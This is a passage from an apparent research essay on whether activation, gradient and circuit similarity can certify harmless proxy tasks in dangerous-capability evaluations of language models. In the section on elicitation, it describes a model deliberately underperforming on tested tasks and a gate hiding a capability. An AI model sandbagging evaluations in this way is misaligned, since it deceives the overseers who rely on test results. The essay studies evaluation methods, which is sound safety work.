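To test whether the shared components caused the damage, Li and colleagues froze them and fine-tuned the rest of the model. Performance on the second task was better than after ordinary fine-tuning in all nine combinations they report, by 4% to 46% in Llama-3.2-1B and by 2% to 84% in Qwen2-0.5B. This is better evidence than the correlations because the researchers changed only which parameters were trainable.

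It still doesn't show that the shared components were responsible. Freezing any large part of a model limits how much training can change it, which would probably protect its performance on other tasks to some degree. Li and colleagues do not report a run with the same number of random components frozen, although their corruption experiment shows how large random effects can be. They also don't report how well the partly frozen models learned the first task. If those models learned less, they would also have had less opportunity to forget.

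### Backup components and alternative circuits

An intervention can miss a component that both tasks use. Suppose a network produces repairs with strength r = b·max(h₁, h₂), where both units detect the fault. Setting either unit to 0 changes nothing, because the other still detects the fault. The repairs stop only when both are removed. A researcher who removed one unit at a time would wrongly conclude that the task uses neither. Removing the units as a pair would reveal the error here, but Gemma-2-9B has 672 attention heads, which make 225,456 pairs, and more than two heads may back each other up.

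After switching the task, Mohapatra and Bassett restored individual heads to their original outputs. These heads had largely switched to the other fact, but restoring any one of them reversed only 0.6% to 1.6% of the shift in the model's answer. Most of the effect must have passed through other components. Whether these were backups or many heads that each contributed a little, removing heads one at a time would have greatly understated how much the answer depended on them together.

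A task can also have more than one circuit. Rai and colleagues cite work from 2026 that found several circuits with little overlap that could each support the same task. A low Jaccard index between a proxy and a target may therefore reflect which of these circuits the search happened to find. A failed transfer may also be misleading, because the search keeps enough connections to account for one variant and may drop a route that the full model uses for both.

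Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, found a common core in seemingly different search results. They studied a mistake in which Llama-3.1-8B becomes more likely to repeat an answer that appeared earlier in the prompt. For example, the model is more likely to give "Tokyo" as the capital of China after reading "The capital of Japan is Tokyo". For each of 19 types of relation, they searched for 80 attention heads whose removal reduced the mistake. The searches returned different sets, and each set worked best on its own type of relation.

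But the searches found some heads repeatedly. Removing 80 heads found by a single search over all the relations worked about as well as removing the specialised sets. On a scale where 1 means that the removal exactly cancels the harm from the earlier answer, the average was 1.46 for the common set, 1.40 for the specialised sets and 0.08 for heads that the searches rarely found. Zheng and Shi conclude that little overlap between sets of heads is not enough to show that the mechanisms are separate.

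Most of this evidence comes from models with at most 14 billion parameters, although *Shared Lexical Task Representations* also covers one with 70 billion. The tasks are also short. In the circuit comparisons of Rai and colleagues, the model only had to produce the next word or number. Their method needs an altered prompt that lines up with the original token by token, and one right answer to compare with wrong ones. A plan for laboratory work or an attack on a company's network may take thousands of steps and succeed in many ways, so it does not meet these requirements.

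Circuit studies are also limited to tasks the model can already do. Rai and colleagues left GPT-2 Small out of the addition experiments because it got every problem wrong, and a circuit for behaviour a model doesn't show has no clear meaning. So if a model fails a proxy task, it has no working circuit for that task to compare with the target task's circuit.

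## When one of the two tasks is harmful

Developers train chat models to refuse requests that could cause harm. These models react differently to dangerous and harmless requests, and the reaction appears in the activations and gradients that similarity measures use. For example, repairing a fault in a program and exploiting that fault in someone else's system both require finding it, but only the second task triggers the model's reaction to dangerous requests. The activations and gradients for the two tasks could therefore differ even if the model finds the fault in the same way. Requests to break into a bank's network and to forge a passport both trigger the reaction, so they could produce similar activations and gradients despite needing different skills.

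### Separate directions for harmfulness and refusal

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters had separate internal signals for harmfulness and refusal, which earlier work often assumed were the same. Chat software adds a few formatting tokens after the user's request. The researchers compared activations at the last token of the request with those at the last formatting token. At each position, they computed one average for harmful requests the model refused and another for harmless requests it accepted. They then checked which average was closer to the activations for requests the model got wrong.

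At the end of the user's text, activations for harmful requests that the model accepted were mostly closer to the harmful average, and activations for harmless requests that it refused were mostly closer to the harmless average. After the formatting tokens, the pattern reversed, and activations grouped by whether the model refused.

The difference between the harmful and harmless averages at the first position gives a harmfulness direction, and the difference between the refused and accepted averages at the second position gives a refusal direction. In Llama 2, the average cosine similarity between the two directions was only about 0.1. Zhao and colleagues tested whether the directions have different effects. After each harmless request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed many answers from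 "No" to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction left most at "No".

When an evaluator compares two tasks, the distortion depends on where in the prompt the activations are taken. Activations at the end of the user's text mostly reflect harmfulness, while those at the end of the whole prompt mostly reflect refusal. Zhao and colleagues also found that refusal directions were more alike across risk categories than harmfulness directions were, so two unrelated dangerous tasks could look especially similar at the end of the whole prompt.

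Gradients have a related problem, because a safety-trained model assigns a very low probability to the opening of a successful answer to a dangerous request. Suppose an answer has 100 tokens, and the model assigns a probability of 0.01 to the first and 0.9 to each of the others, with the remaining probability at each token on a single alternative. The squared length of the error is then 1.96 for the first token and 1.98 for the other 99 together (0.02 each). If the activations are of similar size and each token is treated as a separate example, the first token contributes about half of the total on the Fisher diagonal. That token mostly reflects whether the model complies, which matters in every task it would refuse.

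### What subtracting a direction corrects

One possible remedy is to remove the harmfulness and refusal directions before comparing the tasks. If v is a unit vector along one of them, we replace each activation vector h with h − (h · v)v, which sets its component along v to 0. Centring instead subtracts the same vector from every activation vector.

In a simple example, activations have three coordinates, which represent fault-finding, computer security as a topic, and harmfulness. The exploit task has activations (1, 2, 2) and the repair task has (1, 2, 0), so their cosine is 0.75. Removing the third coordinate makes them identical, with a cosine of 1. But it also raises the cosine between the exploit task and summarising the history of computer viruses, which has activations (0, 2, 0), from 0.67 to 0.89, even though the summary requires no fault-finding. Topic and format would still affect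 the similarity even if harmfulness were removed perfectly.

Researchers also have to estimate the direction from examples. If the harmful examples are about hacking and weapons and the harmless ones are everyday requests, the estimate will mix harmfulness with topic. In the exploit and repair example, the estimated direction might be (0, 1, 1)/√2. Removing it leaves (1, 0, 0) for the exploit task and (1, 1, −1) for the repair task, which lowers their cosine from 0.75 to 0.58 even though both tasks need the same skill.

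Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, found evidence of such mixing in five models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. For each model, Schwarz estimated a direction from 100 harmful and 100 everyday requests, then tested it on 70 pairs, each with a harmful and a legitimate request on the same topic and with similar phrasing. The AUROC, which is the probability that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one, was at least 0.996 on broad test data but only 0.701 to 0.860 on the pairs. A threshold meant to catch about 95% of harmful requests also flagged 69% to 99% of the legitimate requests in the pairs, but at most 1.2% of the harmless requests in a standard test set. The directions seem to have responded largely to the topic.

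The harmful request scored higher than its partner in 83% to 93% of pairs, so the scores did not reflect topic alone. Training on the pairs worked much better, with an AUROC of at least 0.98 on held-out pairs in the three models tested. Matched examples are therefore better for estimating the direction. But a classifier that used only the words of the requests reached an AUROC of 0.955 after the same kind of training, and activations did not detectably improve on text alone. So even a direction estimated from matched pairs may partly reflect wording. The pairs are also artificial, because language models wrote them, although Schwarz reviewed every one.

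Subtracting a direction from saved activations also can't recover computation that the model never did. If the model refuses to write an exploit, the activations that follow come from writing a refusal, and refusals of unrelated requests will have similar activations because their wording is similar. The comparison has to use runs in which the model attempts both tasks, for example runs of a version without refusal training. The result then depends on eliciting the model's best performance equally well on both tasks.

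### Harmless data that resembles harmful data

*What is in Your Safe Data?* (He, Xia and Henderson, 2024) ranked harmless examples from ordinary instruction datasets by how close they were to harmful ones in activations and gradients. Fine-tuning on the closest examples weakened a model's refusals much more than fine-tuning on random ones. But the closest examples were often lists and arithmetic, which suggests that format strongly influenced the measures.

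Neither type of closeness was fully reliable. Closeness to harmful gradients alone did not correctly rank the examples by how much they weakened refusals, and on school mathematics problems, the ranking by activations was reversed. These results show that an evaluator who searched for the nearest harmless neighbours of a dangerous task might mostly find examples with the same layout. They don't show that the measures would miss shared skills, because He and colleagues were studying which data damages safety training.

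Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, studied whether safety training wears off more easily when its data resembles the data used for later fine-tuning. They trained a version of Llama 2 on general conversations and examples of safe answers to harmful requests. They chose the safety examples either at random or to be as similar or as dissimilar as possible to the later task's data, measuring similarity by the cosine between activations at the last token of each answer. They then fine-tuned the model on the later task and tested how harmful its answers were.

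The table gives the results when the later task was Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. Higher scores mean more harmful behaviour.

| Safety examples | Most similar | Random | Least similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 44.7% | 41.3% | 39.7% |
| 1,000 | 48.3% | 56.3% | 45.3% |

Using the most similar examples generally led to more harmful behaviour than using the least similar ones. The gap was largest, at 10.3 percentage points, when the researchers also mixed some safety examples into the later fine-tuning. The pattern did not always hold. Random selection did worst with 1,000 examples, and in one test on another dataset the least similar examples did slightly worse than the most similar. The amount of safety data also mattered, as using the full set of about 7,700 safety examples lowered the score on Alpaca to 32.3%.

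Hsiung and colleagues think that safety training on a narrow range of data is easier to undo when later training covers the same range. If so, activation similarity gives some information about interference between two rounds of training. But the affected behaviour was refusal, so the experiment does not show whether a harmless task exercises the same skill as a harmful one.

### Removing a harmful ability and checking what else breaks

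Unlearning is a more direct way to look for shared abilities. Researchers train a model to do badly on one subject, then check which other subjects get worse. One possible source of questions is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) set from 2024. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) describes it as nearly 4,000 harmless multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that models rarely refuse. If unlearning the biology questions also made the model worse at ordinary virology but not at history, this would suggest that the hazardous and ordinary knowledge overlap.

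Damage to a neighbouring subject would not prove that it shares components with the harmful one, because a crude method could also damage a subject that uses separate components. WMDP questions are also only stand-ins for the harmful task. They mostly avoid refusals because they ask for knowledge related to weapons without asking for help building them.

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, removed parameters instead. They multiplied each parameter by the gradient of the loss on harmful responses, which estimates how setting that parameter to 0 would change the loss. They selected the parameters that contributed most to producing harmful responses, excluded those also important for ordinary instructions, and set the remaining selected parameters to 0. This removed 0.0005% to 0.001% of all parameters, or about 40,000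 to 80,000 in an 8-billion-parameter model. Harmful responses fell sharply, while most scores on general tests changed little, with the largest drop in following instructions.

Removing parameters identified using one kind of harm also reduced other kinds. For example, removing those identified with malware requests reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm. The parameter sets for malware and physical harm overlapped substantially, while those for a harmful category and a trivia test had almost no overlap. Some of this contrast probably comes from the method, which excludes parameters important for ordinary tasks before comparing the sets.

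Writing malware and writing hate speech require very different knowledge, so the shared parameters probably have more to do with producing harmful responses in general. The models could still recognise harmful requests and explain their risks after the removal, and fine-tuning on a few harmful examples largely restored the harmful responses. An evaluator who used this kind of overlap to choose a proxy task for writing malware might therefore choose hate speech over harmless programming, even though programming is much closer to the skill of writing malware.

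Orgad and colleagues tried to remove factual knowledge in the same way, but could not separate it from the model's other abilities. They did not test hazardous facts specifically. If these behave like other facts, dangerous tasks may share much of their knowledge with harmless ones, even though the ability to produce harmful responses is partly separate.

The separation was also much clearer in models with safety training than in their pretrained versions. It emerged gradually across the published versions of OLMo 3 from successive training stages, especially after training on preferences between answers. Safety training could therefore make a harmful task and a harmless one look less similar without changing the information the model contains about either. Developers with both versions could check for this by measuring the tasks' similarity before and after safety training.

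### Matched harmful and harmless tasks

A proper test of similarity measures needs pairs of tasks that require the same work but differ in whether the result is harmful. *V3AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, October 2026) provides such pairs for coding agents, which are models that edit files, run programs and use other software. It has 212 risk tasks, each with a twin that requires the same operations but has no trap. In one kind of risk task, the agent installs a package that secretly sends login details to an outside server. Automatic checks of records such as the server's logs determine whether harm occurred.

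Feng and colleagues use the twins to distinguish safe behaviour from incompetence. An agent's result on a risk task counts towards its safety score only if the agent can complete the harmless twin. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, completed 92.0% of the twins when run in Claude Code and caused harm in 20.9% of the eligible risk tasks. Both versions use fake login details and disposable systems, so researchers can safely observe the agent on the harmful task as well as on its twin. The pairs are less informative about rare dangerous skills, because many of the risk tasks test whether an agent avoids a trap during ordinary work.

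Other benchmarks change even less between the two versions. In *SEAM* (2026), an agent operates a computer, and the harm appears only when the agent combines facts about a person and an object from different screens. Changing one fact about the object makes the same workflow safe. *RuntimeTickets* (2026) has 60 pairs of add-on instructions for agents. In 48 of them, the harmful version is the harmless one with extra text inserted, and both versions of every pair run the same trusted task. It also records how many files and lines differ between the versions.

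Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, created 70 harmful and 70 harmless web tasks with similar instructions. They fine-tuned three models on a separate set of harmless web tasks. The table shows the results before and after fine-tuning. The harmless tasks in the second column come from another benchmark, so only changes within a column are comparable.

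| Model | Harmless tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.4% → 22.4% | 23.8% → 61.9% | 31.7% → 7.9% |
| GLM-4-9B | 5.5% → 17.0% | 27.0% → 54.0% | 3.2% → 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.0% → 7.3% | 14.3% → 57.1% | 3.2% → 12.7% |

For Llama, weaker refusals could account for much of the increase in completed harmful tasks. But Qwen refused more often after training and still completed four times as many harmful tasks as before. Most likely, the models became better at operating websites and could use that skill for harmful tasks too. This is behavioural evidence that harmless and harmful tasks can share a capability, although it doesn't show which components they share.

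Hahm and colleagues also applied linear probes to the models' activations to distinguish harmful inputs from harmless ones. Schwarz did something similar with pairs of text requests. Both studies measure how the inputs differ, but an evaluator needs to know what the tasks have in common. A probe can separate two tasks perfectly even if the model performs both in the same way, as with the activations (1, 2, 2) and (1, 2, 0) in the example above. Whether internal similarity on matched pairs reflects a shared skill appears to be an open question.

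The benchmarks could help answer it, but a high score between twins would not be enough. Twins share a topic, a format and most of their text, so almost any measure would rate them as similar. Researchers could compare each harmful task with its twin, with a harmless task on the same topic that requires different operations, and with a harmful task that requires a different skill. A useful measure should rank the twin as most similar. A measure would probably be detecting harmfulness or refusal if it ranked the other harmful task first, and topic or format if it ranked the same-topic task first.

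They could then remove the components the model uses for the twin and check whether the model also fails at the harmful task while still completing the other two. But runs in V3AST-Bench average 14.7 turns, which is too long for current methods of finding circuits.

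## Can a similarity score certify a stand-in task?

If a model fails a proxy task, evaluators can conclude that it cannot do the target task only if the target demands everything the proxy demands. Otherwise, the model might be failing at something the target doesn't need. Concluding from a pass that the model can do the target is valid only if the proxy demands everything the target demands.

Failing the proxy shows that a model can't do the target only if the target demands every ability the proxy does, while passing the proxy shows that it can do the target only if the proxy demands every ability the target does. The level of each ability matters too, so failing a proxy that requires more accurate fault-finding than the target doesn't show that a model can't do the target. A necessary component of the target demands only what the target itself demands, which is why Redwood Research allows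 proxies made from a target's easier components.

A high similarity score implies neither kind of containment. Cosine similarity, CKA, RSA, Fisher alignment and the Jaccard index are also symmetric. They give the same number whichever task is the proxy, so they can't show which of the two conclusions is justified.

### A proxy with four of the target's five steps

Suppose the proxy has four steps, and the target has the same four plus a fifth. Each step contributes a gradient of length 1, perpendicular to the others, so the proxy's gradient is (1, 1, 1, 1, 0) and the target's is (1, 1, 1, 1, 1). Their cosine similarity is 4/(2 × √5), or 0.89. The model succeeds 90% of the time on each shared step and 5% of the time on the fifth. If the steps are independent, it completes the proxy 0.9⁴ = 66% of the time and the target 3% of the time.

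An evaluator who concluded from the proxy that the model can do the target would raise a false alarm. If we swap the tasks, so that the five-step task is the harmless proxy and the four-step task is the target, the model fails the proxy 97% of the time and the cosine is still 0.89. An evaluator who took this as proof that the model can't do the target would miss a dangerous ability, because the model succeeds at the target two times out of three.

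Even a 3% success rate may not be reassuring, because over 100 independent attempts the chance of at least one success is about 95%. Duvenaud describes how his team decided what success rate was acceptable by working backwards from the hundreds of thousands of interactions a model might have in a year of use.

The example assumes that every step contributes equally to the gradient, but a step the model usually fails would normally contribute more. If each step is a choice between two answers, the size of the error is proportional to the probability the model assigns to the wrong answer, which is 0.1 for the shared steps and 0.95 for the fifth. The cosine then falls to 0.21. A gradient comparison would therefore reveal an important difference, but the cosine would still be the same if the tasks were swapped.

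A directional measure would do better, because it could show that the target contains all four of the proxy's steps but also has a fifth that the proxy lacks. For real models, the closest equivalent is testing whether one task's circuit works on the other. Rai and colleagues did this in both directions, though one-way transfer can occur without containment. If evaluators know the steps well enough to compare them one by one, they may be able to check containment that way, without any internal measure.

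### The argument for certification

*Safety case template for frontier AI* calls the use of a proxy a substitution, meaning that it replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about something similar. The similarity itself is a separate claim that needs its own evidence. In a footnote, *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) mentions that developers could, in theory, argue for inability from an understanding of the AI system instead of from task results. A similarity score could combine the two approaches by using internal evidence to justify the substitution. To certify that failure on a proxy means inability on the target, the following would all have to be true:

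1. A high score shows that the model causally uses the same components for both tasks.
2. The model fails the proxy because of something the target also demands.
3. The evaluators elicit the proxy as well as an attacker could elicit the target.
4. Scores this high have reliably gone with correct predictions for tasks whose results are known.
5. The relationship holds for the model that the developer wants to release.
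6. The evaluators have the data they need to compute the score.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* suggests that developers could assign a probability to each claim in a safety argument and combine the probabilities. If these six claims were independent and each had a probability of 90%, the probability that all were true would be 53%. Without independence, it could be from 40% to 90%.

### Causal sharing

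Two tasks can get a high similarity score because they share a topic, a format or a set of documents, even if the model uses entirely different components for each. The usual way to test for this is to remove the components the model needs for the stand-in task and check that it then fails the target task but not matched control tasks.

However, that experiment requires a model that succeeds at both tasks, and nobody needs to certify that such a model is incapable. Researchers could establish the sharing in a more capable model and assume that the weaker one is organised the same way, but they would also need evidence for that assumption.

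In *Benchmark Profiling*, Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025) combined gradients and interventions to check what ordinary benchmarks measure. They used o4-mini, an OpenAI language model, to generate 2,000 multiple-choice questions for each of ten abilities, such as deductive reasoning or recalling details from a passage. For each ability, they estimated the importance of every parameter in the model being tested by multiplying the parameter by its gradient. They then set the top 1.024% of parameters in that model's multilayer perceptrons (the blocks of neurons between attention layers) to 0 and reran the benchmarks. They defined an ability's impact on a benchmark as the resulting loss of accuracy divided by the model's original advantage over chance.

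Benchmarks often depended on abilities other than the ones they are known for. LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, depended more on reasoning about time and everyday causes than on deduction. CommonsenseQA and Natural Questions Open, both often classed as tests of knowledge, depended on quite different abilities. An evaluator who matched a proxy to a target by their labels could easily pair two tasks that depend on different abilities.

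The labels for the removed parameters may also be unreliable. When Kim and colleagues removed the parameters labeled as quantitative reasoning from Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 77.3% to 74.2%, a relative drop of 4%. Accuracy on Natural Questions Open, a trivia test, fell from 17.9% to 13.6%, a relative drop of 24%. Answering trivia may use some of the same parameters, or the model's weak performance on trivia may be easier to disrupt.

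Comparisons based on sparse autoencoders introduce a second stand-in, because the autoencoder only approximates the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that a mechanism missing from the approximation may still exist in the model, since the two can produce the same output in different ways. It suggests developing a theory to bound how much their internal computations can differ for a given reconstruction quality. Without such a bound, a list of shared features can't show that a dangerous mechanism is absent.

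### The part that limits performance

Even when two tasks are known to share most of their components, a model can fail one because of a component the other lacks. In the example with the swapped tasks, the model fails the five-step proxy because of the one step that isn't shared. That failure provides no evidence about the target, however accurately the score measures the overlap.

Evaluators can investigate this by recording where the model fails. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* recommends defining milestones within a task so that evaluations capture gradual improvement, and those milestones would also show which step stopped the model. If the target task clearly requires that step, failing the proxy is informative about the target. This behavioural evidence would often answer the question better than a score based on the model's internals.

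Certifying a stand-in task is harder when several abilities together limit performance. Duvenaud's team considered setting a combined threshold for hacking, planning and social engineering, but found that it could not defend any one combination. A similarity score would have the same problem because it adds up shared abilities, while success may depend on the weakest ability or on how well one compensates for another.

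Factors outside the model may also limit performance. In a task where a person uses an AI's advice, that person's skill, equipment and patience can decide the outcome. Activations and gradients describe only the model's contribution to the task.

### Equal elicitation

*Safety Cases* asks developers to show that a model still fails the proxy tasks after fine-tuning on them, with a comfortable safety margin. This is sensible, but an attacker could still get more out of the model on the target task. *Safety case template for frontier AI* notes that a state might have a private database of vulnerabilities, which would make better training data than anything the evaluators have. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* says that how much elicitation is enough is still an open question, because someone can always find another way to improve performance.

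The model might also underperform deliberately on particular tasks. Redwood Research imagines a developer who has ten dangerous tasks, trains the model on five of them and tests it on the rest. If the model underperforms only when tested on colluding with other AIs, training on the first five might never correct this.

Training on a proxy whose gradient is similar to the target's should also improve the target, but a gradient comparison can miss the similarity between two tasks when the model underperforms. Suppose the one-unit network multiplies its report by a gate g, which is 0 when the network underperforms. The gradient for the report task is then zero for the shared parameter a and nonzero only for g, so it is perpendicular to the gradient for the repair task, even though the same unit finds the fault for both tasks. The low score would correctly predict that a first training step on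 repair won't help with reports, but an attacker who opened the gate would immediately have a working report function.

### Calibration against known results

With a calibrated score, evaluators would know how often a proxy with a similarity of, say, 0.9 had led to the wrong conclusion. Measuring this takes many pairs of tasks for which both results are known. If the model failed the proxy in n independent pairs and never succeeded at the target, the 95% upper confidence bound on the error rate would still be about 3/n. To show that the model can do the target task in fewer than 1% of cases where it fails the proxy, researchers would need about 300 such pairs without an error.

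They could use pairs of harmless tasks, but would then have to assume that the result also applies to dangerous ones. Calibration of any kind is rare in safety testing. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) found that benchmarks rarely specify what real-world quantity their scores approximate. For example, reducing a toxicity score from 0.48 to 0.23 doesn't necessarily halve users' exposure to harm.

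General ability can also make scores on the proxy and the target correlate, if stronger models do better on both, even when the tasks share nothing more specific. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) controlled for scores on two general-knowledge tests when comparing safety benchmarks. AgentHarm, which measures how readily AI agents carry out harmful requests, still had a correlation of 0.72 with resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to bypass a model's refusals). But the uncertainty interval ran from 0.17 to 0.97, and the two benchmarks partly measure the same thing.

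*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) distinguishes whether a test covers the relevant domain from whether its scores predict what happens in use. An internal similarity score is at best evidence of coverage. Its predictive value has to be tested separately, and even a repeatable score can leave out an important part of the domain.

### An index made from 18 ratings

Vaccaro and colleagues make the most explicit proposal for using similarity to decide whether one task can stand in for another. Their index uses human ratings of the tasks instead of a model's activations or gradients, but it faces many of the same problems. They describe it as an example for others to refine. Each task gets 18 ratings: four on thinking (such as complexity and expertise), six on subject knowledge, four on resources and four on risk. The similarity of two tasks is calculated from a weighted comparison of their ratings.

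In their example, the proxy is to design a protocol for making a harmless protein from mail-order materials, and the target is to write a plan for acquiring biological materials that could be misused. They report a similarity of 0.78. The paper doesn't list the weights behind this figure, but it includes both sets of ratings. The unweighted cosine similarity between them is 0.90. Subtracting each task's average rating first, which turns the cosine into a correlation, lowers it to 0.42.

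The plain cosine is high mainly because every rating is positive. An imaginary task rated 0.5 on everything would have a cosine of 0.92 with the target, higher than the actual proxy's. Subtracting the average corrects for this and gives a correlation of 0.42. The correlation rises to 0.95 without the four risk ratings (how detectable, reversible, scalable and immediate the harm is), on which the proxy and the target are near opposites. A harmless proxy is supposed to differ from its target in risk, so an index meant to compare skills should probably leave these ratings out.

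The printed formula also divides by the weighted sums of the ratings instead of the lengths of the vectors, so the result depends on the scale of the weights. With 18 equal weights, the similarity is 1.08 if the weights add up to 1 and 0.06 if each weight is 1.

Vaccaro and colleagues then convert similarity S into the probability that a proxy is valid, using the formula 1/(1 + e^(−0.75 − 1.59S)). A similarity of 0.78 gives 88%. They chose the two parameters for illustration, and real ones would have to come from data. The chosen values are generous, because the probability is already 68% at a similarity of 0. It rises only to 91% at a similarity of 1, so the index has little effect on the decision.

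The passing threshold differs between the main text and the appendix. The main text gives an R² above 0.25 as an example, which requires a correlation above 0.5. The appendix recommends a correlation of 0.25, or an R² of about 0.06. Neither threshold ensures that the proxy predicts the right level of uplift on the target. Uplift in this framework is a person's performance with AI divided by their performance without it. If three models had uplifts of 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 on the proxy and 5, 10 and 15 on the target, the correlation would be exactly 1, yet the proxy would make all three look almost harmless.

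The appendix's method for validating a proxy is to measure uplift on both the proxy and the target across many pairs, but researchers often can't do this when the target is dangerous. The main text proposes testing the proxy first on similar, safe tasks. This would be useful, but researchers would still have to rely on the similarity index to extend the results to the dangerous task.

### A laboratory trial with a harmless virus

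Evaluators currently rely on expert judgement to choose the closest proxies. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the laboratory trial of 153 novices that found no significant effect from AI. The dangerous skill of interest was viral reverse genetics (making a virus from its known genetic sequence), but the participants worked with a harmless adeno-associated virus that makes cells glow green.

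Over eight weeks, participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory. The core sequence was growing human cells, assembling two pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 participants with AI completed it (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%). An advisory board with experts in biosecurity, virology and national security advised on the design. Hong and colleagues describe the tasks as a model of the dangerous workflow, but give no numerical measure of how similar the tasks are to it.

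The proxy was easier than the target in some ways. Hong and colleagues left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, simplified the DNA assembly, and did not ask participants to link the steps into one continuous project. Someone who can't complete the proxy is therefore unlikely to complete the target.

The proxy also had demands that the target lacks. Participants couldn't ask anyone for help, and the rules forbade studying the techniques outside the sessions. An attacker could do both and might have more than eight weeks, so some of the participants who failed might have succeeded under an attacker's conditions.

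The experts also misjudged how hard the work would be. In a companion study, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted completion rates of 27% with AI and 12% without it. DNA assembly and virus production were harder than expected, while growing cells was easier, even though people usually learn the skills for it from a mentor. Experts may judge similarity better than difficulty, but an argument from a proxy depends on knowing which steps are hard.

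An internal measure might show whether a model answers questions about the harmless virus in the same way as questions about a dangerous one. This would matter most for the DNA assembly, where models often gave participants incorrect sequences and reagents. The measure could not show whether a novice can keep cells alive. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because watching someone do the work teaches things that text does not.

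The trial also shows why results on written tasks need calibration. According to a table compiled by Vaccaro and colleagues, Anthropic found an uplift of 2.5 from Claude Opus 4 when people drafted plans for acquiring bioweapons. Opus 4 was one of several models available in the laboratory trial, where the equivalent ratio for completing the core sequence was 0.79. Few people finished, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.24 to 2.62, and includes 2.5. The trial was the largest of its kind but still too small to calibrate a proxy precisely.

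### The next model

A certificate for one model may not apply to its successor. If the success rate on the fifth step rises from 5% to 90% in the next model, success on the five-step target rises from 3% to 59%. The evaluators' measurements would not change, because success on the four-step proxy would still be 66% and, with equal gradients, the cosine would still be 0.89.

Kim and colleagues compared how three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters depended on the ten abilities. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity between two models' profiles for the same benchmark ranged from 0.53 to 0.89, with a mean of 0.64. They interpret this as broad consistency, but their formula also gives 0.64 for two evenly spaced profiles that rank the ten abilities in opposite order, so the mean is weak evidence that a result for one model will hold for another. Ruis and colleagues found almost no correlation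 between the influence profiles of two models trained on the same data.

Redwood Research limits its analysis to cases where both the model and its deployment stay fixed, and recommends repeating the evaluation as conditions change. A similarity score could also be recomputed, since that costs less than a laboratory trial. Repeating the calibration would cost much more, but without it the evaluators would not know whether a score of 0.89 still means the same thing.

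### Who could hold the dangerous data

Every internal measure needs inputs for the target task. Gradients and influence functions also need good answers, such as working exploits or laboratory protocols. A proxy can still serve its purpose after these dangerous answers are collected, because computing the score doesn't involve carrying them out. A government laboratory could store known exploits securely, compute the gradients on an isolated computer and release only the final score. The model would not have to write an exploit or use any tools, so the test would involve no agent that could escape.

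Parts of this arrangement already appear in proposals for safety testing. *Safety case template for frontier AI* recommends that developers work with national cybersecurity authorities, because some attack methods are secret. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that national AI safety institutes keep access-controlled repositories and review the methods of sensitive studies before data collection begins.

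The reply works for some written tasks. But evaluators who have the target task's inputs and a safe way to score answers don't need a proxy, because they can give the model the target task itself. If they have good answers but no safe way to score new ones, they can measure the probability the model assigns to the known answers. This is also more direct than comparing gradients, though it may miss a model that would solve the task differently.

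A secure similarity score is therefore most useful when evaluators have some good answers but can't run the full task. For example, they might have logs of a long attack that would be too risky to repeat. The score does not apply to the physical part of laboratory work, which has no written answer from which to compute a gradient. Evaluators may also have too few examples for a stable score, and an attacker may know methods missing from their collection.

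Publishing the scores could itself create a risk. If the institute ranked harmless tasks by how much they improve performance on a dangerous one, an attacker could use the ranking to choose which freely available data to train on. The institute might therefore have to keep the rankings secret, which would make them harder for other researchers to check.

### No published use found

Three arXiv searches on 5 December 2026 returned 12 papers, none of which used activations, gradients or influence functions to validate a proxy for a dangerous capability. Two of the searches covered papers since June 2025, and the third covered papers since January 2026. The searches did not cover the wider web, the news or older papers, and most of the 12 papers were checked using excerpts, so a published example may well exist.

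The closest study, by Kim and colleagues, covers ordinary benchmarks. *DANGERLENS* (2026) examines dangerous knowledge, specifically whether models that refuse equally often can differ in how accessible hazardous concepts are inside them. This could give evaluators a reason not to treat two models as equally safe just because their refusal rates match, but it does not show whether a harmless task predicts a dangerous one.

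### More modest uses

Internal measures could still help evaluators reject bad proxies. Rejecting a proxy takes less evidence than certifying one, because rejecting a good proxy wastes time, while accepting a bad one could lead to the release of a dangerous model. If a control task that doesn't require the relevant skill scores as high as the proxy, the score is no reason to trust the proxy. The case against the proxy is stronger if a capable model can still do the target task after researchers remove the components it needs for the proxy, unless backup components have taken over. A low score alone is weaker evidence, since a difference in format could explain it.

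Evaluators could also use the measures to rank several proxies for the same target and decide which to develop further. Similar rankings based on gradients have often found useful training data. Evaluators should choose the measure, layer and inputs before seeing the results. If 20 unsuitable proxies each have an independent 5% chance of scoring high by accident, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. *Safety case template for frontier AI* warns that commercial pressure could also lead evaluators to prefer tasks that the model does badly on. A developer with many candidates and several similarity measures could probably find a proxy that the model fails but that still looks close to the target.

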